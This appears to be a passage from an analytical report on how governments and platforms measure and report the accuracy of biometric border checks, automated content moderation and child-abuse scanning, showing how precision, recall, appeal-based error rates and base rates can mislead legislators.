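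- The software correctly matched 98 percent of travellers' photographs with the galleries, which met CBP's accuracy goal.
- It matched a traveller to the wrong photograph less than 0.1 percent of the time, which also met the goal.
- The cameras captured about 80 percent of the travellers they were supposed to photograph, well short of the goal of 97 percent.

The system verified about 78 percent of those travellers (80 percent multiplied by 98 percent). A legislator told only that the system was 98 percent accurate might assume it had checked nearly everyone who left.

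The testers traced the gap to broken cameras, badly configured equipment and decisions by airline staff. To speed up boarding, some staff left out whole categories of people, such as families and wheelchair users, and checked their passports by eye. The people left out may be harder to photograph or match than the rest. If the cameras had photographed everyone, the match rate could have been anywhere from 78 to 98 percent.

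GAO recommended in 2020 that CBP make a plan to meet the photo-capture goal. CBP agreed, but by June 2022 officials had removed the goal from their draft requirements and were waiting for the department to approve the change. They said that airlines take part voluntarily and that CBP has too few staff to watch every gate. These are fair reasons for missing the goal but weaker reasons for dropping it, because the capture rate measures the share of departing travellers the system checks.

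CBP also monitored accuracy by sampling two flights per airport each week. GAO warned that this could miss bad lighting in one terminal for days or weeks, and recommended automatic warnings when performance fell below the required level. CBP later added performance reports by flight and outage notifications, and GAO accepted these changes.

By July 2022, CBP had introduced face matching at departure gates in 32 airports, including six that no longer used it. McConvey puts the number at 66 in October 2026. DHS OIG found that the departure programme kept no data on mismatches, so at the time of the audit nobody could have counted impostors among departing travellers, as had been done for arrivals.

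### From 600 impostors to 22,000 interceptions

CBP's cumulative totals since 2018 cover more than airport arrivals. Biometric Update's *CBP biometric facial comparison boosts fast secure processing at US border entries* gives an early total, and Federal News Network gives a later one. Identity Week reports the figures that CBP's Diane Sabatino announced at a conference in 2025.

| Source | Travellers processed | Reported detections | Detections per million travellers |
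|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric Update | over 68 million | about 600 impostors | 9 |
| Federal News Network | 223 million | over 1,600 impostors | 7 |
| Identity Week | over 803 million | 22,000 "positive interceptions" | 27 |

CBP processed another 580 million travellers between the last two totals and added about 20,400 detections, or 35 per million. The rate between the first two totals was about 6.5 per million, so detections became more than five times as frequent.

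The count may have risen because CBP extended face matching to places with more impostors, as happened at the pedestrian crossings. Fraud may have increased, or detection may have improved. CBP may also have changed what it counts. The 600 impostors used genuine documents that belonged to other people, while Identity Week says the 22,000 interceptions involved "false or fraudulent identities", which could include forged passports. Until CBP publishes a yearly count with one definition, broken down by type of crossing, the rise is weak evidence that the technology has improved.

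The newest total, a billion travellers by October 2026, measures only how much CBP uses the system. To estimate the number of impostors from it, analysts would first have to split the total between airports and land crossings, because the airport audit found 0.8 impostors per million travellers, about a tenth of the rate in the early cumulative totals.

Federal News Network also reports that the programme confirmed about 175,000 overstays, people who left after their permitted stay ended. A face match can confirm who is leaving, but CBP has to compare dates to identify an overstay. Airlines already send CBP the names of departing passengers, so it could have identified many of these people without a camera. The useful figure would be the number of overstays that passenger lists had missed or attributed to the wrong person.

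### Refusals under the EU's Entry/Exit System

The European figures are even harder to connect to face matching. The Entry/Exit System started in October 2025 and has been fully operational in 29 countries since 10 April 2026, according to allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026). It stores visitors' passport details, facial images, fingerprints, entries, exits and refusals of entry.

The Brussels Times reported in August 2026 that border guards had refused more than 50,000 entries under the system. Those refused included more than 1,500 people whom the European Commission described as a serious security risk. The September totals from Oslobođenje amount to one refusal for every 3,000 entries, or about one for every 1,500 if the total of 210 million entries includes exits, as the August total did.

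Border guards turn people away for many reasons, such as having no visa, too little money or an entry in a police database, and they did so when they still stamped passports. The new system records these refusals but did not necessarily cause them. In *Neues System*, Kapellari (2026) mentions false identities, terrorism and human trafficking in connection with the refusals. Of these, face and fingerprint checks are best suited to exposing false identities. A guard can find a known terrorism suspect by searching for a name, if the suspect travels under his real name.

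To credit biometrics with a refusal, officials would need to record that a face or fingerprint check first revealed the problem and that a search by name and passport number had found nothing. A count of these refusals would omit people whom the system deterred or missed, but it would give legislators a minimum figure for what biometrics added.

The number of registered crossings also overstates the number of biometric checks. *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that authorities have had to switch the system off when passenger numbers overwhelm it, so some travellers never give biometrics. These gaps fall at the busiest times, which an impostor could predict. An adequate report would give the share of crossings with a completed face or fingerprint check, like the photo-capture rate that CBP planned to drop.

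Detections of false identities may rise in the coming years even if neither the technology nor the travellers change. When a first-time visitor gives a false name, officials have no earlier record in the system to check it against. As the register fills, more people who return under a different identity will have fingerprints on file.

### When travel records stop a family's benefits

Border data can also lead to decisions outside border control. In 2025 the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for thousands of families because travel records suggested that they had left the country for good. HMRC used data matching, which means comparing one set of records with another, rather than AI. The method depended on complete travel records, so a family that flew out of Belfast, returned through Dublin and drove home across the open Irish border could appear to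 have emigrated.

The errors surfaced when families complained after their payments stopped. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, later examined the scheme. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) reports the auditors' finding that HMRC lacked experienced staff and had removed checks against payroll tax records. Those checks could have shown that a parent was still working in the UK. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) adds that the auditors thought HMRC was right to look for innovative solutions.

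Morning Star describes all 23,000 affected families as wrongly stripped of their benefits. That may overstate the errors, since some families may really have moved abroad. But if HMRC had reported only the number of payments it stopped, every mistake would have counted as fraud prevented.

Complaints corrected that impression because the families knew they still lived in the UK and had a reason to speak up. Honest travellers can also complain when a camera fails to match them, and the number who do would be worth publishing. But complaints will not show how often the software accepts impostors, because an impostor will not report the mistake.

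## Platforms' reports on automated content moderation

Users can complain about both kinds of error, because they notice when a platform removes their own posts and can report harmful posts that it leaves up. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish regular reports with totals of removals, user notices and appeals. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must do so twice a year. For each decision to remove or restrict something, platforms must send a "statement of reasons" to a public database. They must also publish "indicators of accuracy" for their automated tools.

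For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million statements of reasons that eight large social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Each statement gives the date of a moderation decision and the grounds for it, and indicates whether software found the post or decided what to do with it. The statements don't include the posts, so researchers can count the decisions but can't check whether any was right. For that, they depend on the accuracy indicators, which platforms at first defined for themselves.

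### TikTok's changing error rate

TikTok (2023) calculated its first error rate for automated removals by counting the content it had reinstated after users appealed, and arrived at about 6 percent. For its second report, which covers October to December 2023, TikTok included a broader range of automated actions and counted the share of original decisions it had overturned, which gave an error rate of 1.4 percent.

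A rate can fall like this even if the software hasn't improved. Suppose software removes 1,000 videos and the platform restores 60 of them after appeals, an error rate of 6 percent. If the platform then adds 3,300 automated actions of a kind that nobody appeals, the rate falls to 60 / 4,300, or 1.4 percent. An error rate based on appeals also counts a wrongful removal as correct if the user does not appeal.

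TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports an accuracy rate of 99.12 percent for the second half of 2024 and 99.2 percent for the first half of 2025, when the company removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. In the second half of 2024, TikTok reinstated almost 1.5 million items after users contested its decisions, according to The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025). If those 1.5 million errors were 0.88 percent of all decisions, TikTok made about 170 million decisions, six times the number of removals in the following half-year. The accuracy rate therefore probably covers many decisions other than removals, or does not count many of the reinstatements as errors.

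TikTok reported about 112 million removals for July to December 2025, four times as many as in the previous half-year. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* points to the inclusion of comments in the total for the first time, a likelier cause than the larger user base and better detection that Social Media Today cites. TikTok's EU audience had grown by only 5 percent.

TikTok also stated that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in that period were "confirmed as correct". This figure is an estimate of precision if moderators rechecked a random sample of removals, but only an upper limit on precision if TikTok counted as correct every removal that no user had successfully appealed. TikTok's statement, as Social Media Today quotes it, fits both methods.

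Worldwide figures give some reason for caution about the error rate that TikTok's EU figure implies. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos from October to December 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review. The reinstated videos were 4.8 percent of those removed, twice the EU rate. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the worldwide total covers only videos and includes removals that people decided on.

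### Accuracy, precision and recall in the 2026 reports

The European Commission's common templates for these reports took effect in July 2025, and platforms published the first reports using them in early 2026. Platforms now have to state the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems. This partly answers Davy's complaint that the Act requires platforms to count their actions but to report almost nothing about whether those actions were right. However, the figures are comparable only if platforms calculate them on similar sets of posts, which they evidently did not do.

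The three figures together show roughly what each platform measured. Let *a* be accuracy, *p* precision, *r* recall, and *b* the share of the assessed posts that truly broke the rules. For each rule-breaking post, the system misses 1 − *r* and wrongly removes *r*(1 − *p*)/*p* innocent ones. All errors together make up 1 − *a* of the posts, so:

*b* = (1 − *a*) / ((1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

The first three columns below come from the platforms' reports, as Trujillo and colleagues compiled them, and the last follows from the formula.

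| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (145%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | about 75% |
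| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | about 59% |

TikTok's figures imply that about 96 percent of the posts it assessed broke its rules, yet it removes only about 0.5 percent of videos uploaded worldwide. It seems to have measured accuracy almost entirely on posts that it or its users had already identified as violations. Its recall of 93.8 percent also equals the share of violating content that TikTok's software handled without human review, according to Social Media Today. TikTok may therefore have calculated recall by dividing the violations its software handled by all the violations it found. If so, violating posts that neither software nor people noticed would not count as misses.

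Facebook's recall of 52 percent means that for every 100 posts its software rightly removed, it missed about 92 that it should have removed. This recall is much lower than TikTok's, but Facebook's near-perfect accuracy suggests that it assessed a mix of posts closer to what users actually upload. Ranking platforms by recall could reward the platform that searched least thoroughly for posts its software had missed.

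YouTube's software apparently caught about one violation in 670 in users' content. Software that removed nothing would have been just as accurate, at 98.92 percent. The recall figure is so low that it may reflect a narrow definition, such as counting only posts that software removed without human involvement. Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall cannot all describe the same posts, because precision of 94 percent and recall of 95 percent guarantee accuracy of almost 90 percent, which is higher than the company reported. Snapchat may have used different samples or averaged results from different countries.

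The templates also require separate figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, since software that works well in English may fail in Maltese. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

### Why Meta's nudity removals doubled

Before platforms published precision figures, appeals were often the best evidence available to outsiders. Davy uses them to examine the last quarter of 2024, when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled to 66.6 million. Actions could have risen because users posted more nudity, Meta got better at finding it, or its systems removed more innocent posts. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, and Davy concludes that wrongful removals rose at least somewhat.

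The appeals data are consistent with a wide range of explanations. The next table shows two ways that 1,000 hypothetical removals could double, with appeals changing as Meta's did.

| | Before | After, with the same precision | After, if every extra removal is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 200 | 1,100 |
| Share of wrongful removals appealed | 50% | 55% | 10% |
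| Successful appeals | 50 | 110 | 110 |
| Unsuccessful appeals | 150 | 90 | 90 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% | 45% |

In the middle column, wrongful removals double only because total removals double. This could happen if users posted more nudity, or if Meta found more of it while making the same proportion of mistakes. In the last column, Meta's systems make far more mistakes, but few of the people affected appeal. Both columns assume that users whose posts broke the rules became less likely to appeal, as they might if many of the extra posts came from automated spam accounts.

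The least likely explanation is that Meta caught more nudity without making more mistakes. Successful appeals would then have doubled only if users whose content was wrongly removed had become much more likely to appeal, or if reviewers had become more lenient. To choose between the other explanations, Meta would need people to recheck a random sample of that quarter's removals.

### Meta's figures for precision

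According to Davy, an independent expert group that Facebook had commissioned asked the company in 2019 to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. The group also wanted it to publish reversal rates, but warned that these "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy". Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although, according to Davy, it already used them internally.

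People disagree about whether a post is hateful or merely rude, but a platform can report that disagreement as a range. Suppose three reviewers recheck 1,000 removals. They all agree that 850 were right and 60 were wrong, and they split over the other 90. Precision, the share of removals that were right, is then between 85 and 94 percent. A much wider range would show legislators that the rule is too vague for people to apply consistently.

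Davy also criticises Meta for not publishing estimates of its precision, but Meta has published them since December 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct. Meta adds that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything users posted. The first figures are shares of removals and the last is a share of all content, a difference like that between London's false alerts per alert and per face. Users posted hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter, and 0.1 percent of 200 billion is 200 million, so the low rate per post could still mean many millions of wrongful removals.

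Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Averages like these can hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. If false positives doubled for one week of a 13-week quarter, the quarter's precision would fall only from 90 to 89.3 percent.

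The figures in Meta's EU reports for the second half of 2025 are higher, at 96 percent for Facebook and 97 percent for Instagram. By that measure, one in 25 removals on Facebook was wrong, compared with about one in ten by the worldwide measure. The EU figures cover only automated moderation, which may make fewer mistakes than people. Meta may also have checked the two sets of decisions differently. A legislator who quotes either figure should therefore specify which decisions it covers.

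### Prevalence and the proactive rate

Precision covers only what a platform removed. Meta describes what users still see by publishing prevalence, the share of views that are of violating content. According to *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), Meta estimates prevalence by labelling samples of content for violations. In the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook was 0.07 to 0.08 percent, or seven or eight views in every 10,000.

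Counting views makes sense because a post that a million people see usually does more harm than one that nobody sees. But it gives little weight to abuse aimed at one person. Fifty cruel comments to a teenager barely affect prevalence if hardly anyone else reads them. Wrongful removals don't raise prevalence either, so a platform could reduce it by removing far too much.

Measured prevalence also depends on how reviewers label the sample. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta attributed the increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. If so, the earlier figures were probably too low, and the increase is not evidence that users saw more nudity.

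Prevalence can also rise for reasons outside a platform's control. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16 percent of views on Facebook in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributed the increase to real-world events, and Instagram's figure rose by the same amount.

In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. In the following report, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. Meta credits the drop to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement. It may well be right, since better software should find more violations. But if similar models also labelled the sample used to measure prevalence, they could miss the same posts in both tasks. Meta could rule this out by having people label part of the sample without seeing the models' labels.

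Platforms also publish a proactive rate. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines it as the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported it. TikTok's worldwide rate was 99.1 percent in late 2025. The rate leaves out violating posts that nobody found, so it differs from recall, which is the share of all violating posts that the software found. Suppose users upload 1,000 violating posts. Software finds 99, a user reports one, and the other 900 stay up. The proactive rate is 99 percent, but recall is 9.9 percent. If users stopped reporting posts, the proactive rate would rise to 100 percent.

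### When reports and the database disagree

Researchers outside the platforms cannot recheck removals, but they can test whether a platform's published totals agree with each other. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared Instagram's first four reports under the Act with one another, the database, the company's risk assessment and an independent audit.

Instagram's total removals fell from 76.3 million in the first report to 6.8 million in the fourth, with no explanation in the reports. Most of the fall was in spam and removals with no named category. In the first report, 71.4 million removals had no named category. The second report introduced a category for spam, which made up 29.6 million of its 37 million removals. Removals in the other named categories, such as nudity and hate speech, were 4.9, 6.0, 5.7 and 3.4 million in the four reports, a fall of 31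 percent from first to last, compared with 91 percent for all removals.

The numbers of closed accounts do not match either. Instagram's second report lists 15.4 million account terminations, while the database has 9 million. The third report lists 18 million, compared with 12.6 million in the database. For the fourth, the database has the higher figure, 23.7 million compared with 18.5 million. Sekwenz and colleagues point to differing categories, since the reports refer to "terminations" and the database to "restrictions". Instagram also acknowledged in its risk assessment that its reporting systems were not always fully aligned. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) says that in some situations the company could not provide data for Instagram alone.

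The common templates have not solved the problem. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the first reports to use the templates. The next table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative in the second half of 2025 for breaches of their own rules. Its two columns should in principle be equal.

| | In the platform's report | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
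| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| YouTube, user content | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.9 million | none |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

Late filing could explain some of the smaller gaps. TikTok's statements reached the database after a median of 17.6 days and X's after 30.9 days, so decisions from late December might be missing. But delays cannot explain why YouTube reported about 175 times as many actions as it filed in the database. Snapchat, by contrast, filed 1.76 million actions that followed notices of illegal content but included only 2,961 in its report. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that platforms may produce the two sets of figures through partly separate processes.

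Legislators also cannot easily tell how much moderation is automated, because the reported figure depends on how each platform fills in the form. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million earlier statements from eight platforms and found that most of the decisions were automated. Facebook and Instagram report extensive automation, yet they marked none of their statements in late 2025 as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as free of automation, although it made practically all of them on the day the user posted the content. Trujillo and colleagues consider that combination implausible.

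Facebook's two totals differ by only 7 percent, which suggests that its record-keeping is fairly sound. But even a perfect match would not be evidence that Facebook's decisions were right, because a wrongful removal counts once in each total.

### Disputes that outsiders decide

Users in the EU can also take disputes to independent bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, judges whether a platform followed its own policies, though platforms do not have to obey its rulings. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the centre began with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to review its moderation.

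Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. It reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 (59 percent). In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content and the centre ruled for the user by default. Counting these defaults as reversals would raise the overturn rate to 88 percent of all decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) states that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 decisions overturned the platform, but that figure appears to include defaults, so it may not be comparable with the 59 percent.

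Among the cases it reviewed, the centre overturned 63 percent of decisions to leave content up, 52 percent of decisions to remove content and 35 percent of account suspensions. Suspensions were the most common complaint, with more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but the centre reviewed fewer than 150 because platforms rarely supplied the content. Platforms sometimes told the centre they could not find the post that had led to the suspension.

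Even in the disputes the centre decided, missing content makes it unclear how often the platforms were wrong. The centre made nearly 1,800 decisions about removed content. It reviewed the content in 591 of these cases and overturned the platform's decision in 306 of those. Since the platforms could have been right or wrong in all the other cases, they could have been wrong in anywhere from 17 to 84 percent of the 1,800. The reviewed cases may not be typical, because the platforms control which content the centre sees.

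These disputes are also a highly selected sample of moderation decisions, because most users never appeal and few of those who appeal then go to an outside body. Campaign groups submit cases in bulk. Three organisations that monitor hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the cases in which the centre reviewed the content, over a third of the total, and the centre sided with them 68 percent of the time. Without their cases, the overall rate would be about 54 percent. The 59 percent therefore does not measure how often platforms are wrong. However, the centre ruled in 1,350 cases that a platform should have removed a post, and appeals against removals cannot identify these errors.

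In disputes over drugs, weapons and other restricted goods, the centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of the 19 decisions to leave content up. This suggests platforms may be enforcing their rules on these goods too strictly. For hate speech, it overturned 45 percent of removals and 70 percent of decisions to leave posts up, so platforms seem to be removing some posts they should keep and keeping some they should remove.

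The centre sided with digiQ, a Slovak group, in 84 percent of the cases where it reviewed the content, the highest rate among the three organisations that monitor hate speech. Most of digiQ's cases were hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or the platforms had not assessed at all. digiQ presumably chose posts that clearly broke the rules, so its success rate does not measure how well the filters work in Slovak. But Facebook and Instagram now report recall for every official EU language, so legislators could compare the figures for Slovak and English.

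## The European Commission's 2025 report on scanning for child abuse material

EU law protects the confidentiality of private messages, so a company needs an exemption to scan them for images of child sexual abuse. Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 created a temporary one for webmail and messaging services that chose to scan. It also required the European Commission to report to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents national governments. The Commission had to consider whether the exemption was proportionate, meaning whether protecting children justified the intrusion on other people's privacy. It also had to consider whether better technology was reducing "the numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)", but the regulation did not require it to consider how many abuse images the scanning missed.

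The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), numbered COM(2025) 740, covers scanning in 2023 and 2024. Five companies sent data: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for young people. None used the Commission's standard form, which they said had arrived too late.

Most of the scanning looks for copies of known abuse images. Software turns each file into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and flags it if the hash matches one on a list. Companies need classifiers to find new images or to detect adults grooming children for abuse. Classifiers estimate from patterns whether an image or conversation is abusive.

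Companies find very little abuse material among the files they scan. LinkedIn scanned over 25 million images and videos from the EU in 2023 and found two abuse images. Microsoft scanned 11.7 billion items worldwide and identified over 32,000 as abuse material, or 0.00027 percent. Meta reported 3.6 million abuse items involving EU users but did not report how many items it had scanned.

### Five companies and three formulas

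| | Error rate, 2023 | Error rate, 2024 | How the company calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 / 1,576) | 0.54% (10 / 1,834) | Automatic flags that reviewers rejected, divided by all automatic flags |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Automatic flags on which moderators took no action, as a share of flags |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after appeals, divided by all items Meta acted on |
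| LinkedIn | 0% (0 / 0) | 0% (0 / 0) | Account restrictions reversed, divided by appeals |
| Microsoft | none | none | Microsoft said it had too little data |

Google and Yubo both measured the share of flags that were wrong, which is 100 percent minus precision. Google's figures cover only hash matching, while Yubo's cover new images and grooming. Recognising a copy of a known file is much easier than judging a conversation, so the large gap between the two companies is not surprising. Google's rate fell as its wrong flags dropped from 18 to 10, but a change that small could be due to chance.

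LinkedIn's figure of zero comes from dividing zero by zero, which has no value, so it isn't a measurement. The company identified only three abuse images in two years. Even if reviewers had confirmed all three, up to 63 percent of its flags could be wrong in the long run, by the same calculation as for Sussex Police's 61 correct alerts.

Microsoft reported no appeals but reversed its decisions on 34 items, so it must have found those errors another way. An error rate based on appeals would have been zero.

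The Commission also cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching tool, produces at most one false positive in 50 billion. If that is a rate per file scanned, Microsoft should expect less than one false match among the 21.3 billion items it scanned in two years. The 34 reversals suggest that most errors have other causes. For instance, someone may have put a lawful image on the list by mistake, and the software would then match copies of it correctly, so tests of the matching alone would not reveal the error.

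### Meta's error rate, calculated two ways

Meta calculated its rate by dividing the number of items it restored by the number it had acted on. Dividing by the number of appeals instead gives a rate of 4.6 percent for 2023, 14 times Meta's figure. The European Commission's previous report, *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023), has the corresponding data for 2022.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
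|---|---|---|---|
| Items Meta acted on | 6.6 million | 3.6 million | 1.5 million |
| Items whose users appealed | 29,000 | 254,500 | 76,900 |
| Items restored | 3,700 | 11,600 | 1,800 |
| Restored, as a share of items acted on | 0.06% | 0.32% | 0.12% |
| Restored, as a share of appeals | 12.8% | 4.6% | 2.3% |

Between 2022 and 2023 the first rate rose more than fivefold, while the second fell by almost two-thirds. A legislator could truthfully claim that Meta's errors had become much more common or much less common. The two rates differ by the share of items that users appealed:

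restored / acted on = (appeals / acted on) × (restored / appeals)

That share rose from 0.4 percent in 2022 to 7.1 percent in 2023. The increase was large enough to raise the first rate even though a smaller proportion of appeals succeeded.

Both rates depend on who appeals, so neither is the true error rate, which is the share of all Meta's actions that were wrong. Some innocent users may decide not to appeal because they are ashamed of the accusation or think an appeal is hopeless, while many guilty users may appeal because they want their accounts back.

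If Meta decided every appeal correctly, between 0.32 and 93 percent of its actions in 2023 were wrong. The top of that range is not believable for software that mostly matches known files, but the appeals data cannot rule it out. Meta did not explain why it restored the 11,600 items. They could be thousands of separate mistakes, or copies of a few popular images that should never have been on the list of known files.

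In 2023 the Commission labelled such figures "appeal reinstate/reversal rates" and warned that the companies' approach did not necessarily match the statistical definition of false positives. In 2025 it presented Meta's figures under the heading "Number and ratios of errors" and left out the warning.

### When 99 percent precision means a 0.1 percent false positive rate

Both of the Commission's reports repeat a claim from Thorn, an American non-profit that makes detection software. According to the Commission, Thorn's classifier can be set to 99 percent precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". But 99 percent precision does not imply a 0.1 percent false positive rate, because precision also depends on how common abusive items are.

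The two figures are compatible only for a particular mix of items. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision gives the share of abusive items, *b*, from the precision *p*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*:

*b* / (1 − *b*) = *fp* / (*r*(1 − *p*))

If the classifier finds every abusive item, *r* is 1, the right-hand side is 0.001 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 0.099, and *b* is about 9 percent. If it finds only 80 percent of them, *b* is 11 percent. Thorn's claim may well be true of a test collection in which roughly one image in eleven was abusive, but private messages contain a far smaller share.

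The next table applies the same classifier, with full recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, to a billion items.

| Share of items that are abusive | Abusive items flagged | Innocent items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 90 million | 910,000 | 99% |
| 0.027% | 270,000 | 1 million | 21% |
| 0.00027% | 2,700 | 1 million | 0.3% |

In the last row, the classifier flags about 370 innocent items for every abusive one. To reach 99 percent precision there, it could flag no more than about one innocent item in 37 million.

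The prevalence of 0.00027 percent is only illustrative. It is the share of items worldwide, not just in the EU, in which Microsoft detected abuse material, and Microsoft's tools will have missed some, especially new images. Even if the true share were 100 times as high, as in the middle row, nearly four out of five flags would be wrong.

A company can improve precision by scanning only accounts already under suspicion, since a larger share of their files will be abusive. It can also have people check the flags before it reports anyone. These checks protect innocent users from false reports to the police, but reviewers still have to open those users' private pictures. Confusing the two rates matters because a legislature deciding whether to allow such scanning would need to know how many pictures reviewers open.

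The Commission's use of "accuracy" is just as confusing. The Commission gives Yubo's accuracy in detecting grooming as 87 percent and says research systems can reach 92 percent. Yubo's figure is the share of flags that moderators confirmed, while the research figure is the share of all the software's predictions that were right, so the five-point difference is not evidence that the research systems are better.

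### Why half of Germany's reports were not about crimes

All five companies send what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit that passes reports on to police around the world. Germany's federal criminal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, according to their joint statement with the interior ministry and the commissioner for child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375, or 48 percent, were not. The share that was not relevant was 50 percent in 2023, based on the 89,336 relevant reports cited in a parliamentary paper (Bundestag, 2025).

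Patrick Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, puts the "actual error rate" of the scanning at 50 to 75 percent and cites the German police and a former EU commissioner. Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning. But the police figure does not measure how often the software is wrong, for several reasons:

- American companies apply American definitions of abuse material. Software can correctly match an image that is on the list but is not illegal in Germany.
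- The reports do not come only from scanned messages. Chat, messaging and email services supplied 36 percent of NCMEC's reports about the EU in 2024, and much of the rest came from social media and gaming platforms.
- The police count reports, and a single report can contain several files.

The 48 percent is still a useful measure of the burden on the police and on the people reported. Officers had to examine almost 100,000 reports about content that was not criminal in Germany. A relevant report is only the start of a case, and a diagram from the BKA, the federal police, shows that officers must then identify the responsible local force and pass the case on.

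The number of reports also depends on what companies can scan. NCMEC's reports about the EU fell by about 30 percent in 2024, and those from chat, messaging and email services fell from 831,700 to 344,200. NCMEC attributes the drop partly to end-to-end encryption, which prevents companies from reading messages. Reports of grooming more than tripled in the same year, to 106,069. Neither the fall in total reports nor the rise in grooming reports is good evidence of how much abuse took place.

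National records are often incomplete as well. NCMEC lists 235,310 reports about Poland in 2022, but Poland told the Commission it had received 145.

### Children identified and offenders convicted

The Commission's total of 22,473 children identified in 2024 includes 19,344 from Germany, or 86 percent. Germany counted victims regardless of how their cases came to light, including cases with no connection to the internet. The Standard's *AI playing a growing role in child sexual abuse, German report warns* (2026) gives the same number as Germany's total of child sexual abuse victims for 2024. Germany's figure therefore cannot be used as a count of children found by scanning.

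Without Germany, the total for 2024 is 3,129. Some of the other countries also included children whom police had found in other ways, and Belgium, Spain, Portugal and Romania supplied no figures for that year. Austria, which counted only children identified from NCMEC reports, found 25 in three years from about 44,000 reports. Dividing the number of children by the number of reports would understate how useful the reports are, since many concern children in other countries or images that police already know.

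The Commission states that it cannot establish a clear link between convictions and companies' reports. Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that their counts were limited to convictions resulting from NCMEC reports. Sweden counted 123 such convictions in 2022, 95 in 2023 and 14 in 2024. The drop may largely reflect how long trials take, as with convictions from American wiretaps.

Breyer argues that without such a link, the system produces "noise" for police rather than useful intelligence. But missing records are not evidence that the reports were useless. Sweden's 232 convictions in three years show that some NCMEC reports lead to convictions, although some of those reports may have come from public posts rather than scanned messages.

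### From insufficient data to "no indications"

The Commission concludes that the available data are "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the derogation (an exemption from a law) is proportionate. Two sentences later it adds that "there are no indications that the derogation is not proportionate".

The Commission gives three main reasons for scanning. Sexual abuse does such severe harm that it would be wrong to set a minimum number of children whom scanning must rescue. Human reviewers confirm the overwhelming majority of what the software flags. According to the available data, police identified thousands of children and companies removed millions of images and videos, which spares victims the further circulation of that material.

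Breyer calls the Commission's conclusion an "argument from ignorance". He argues that data too poor to show that a law is bad are also too poor to show that it is good, and that legislators who restrict a fundamental right must show that the restriction is necessary and works.

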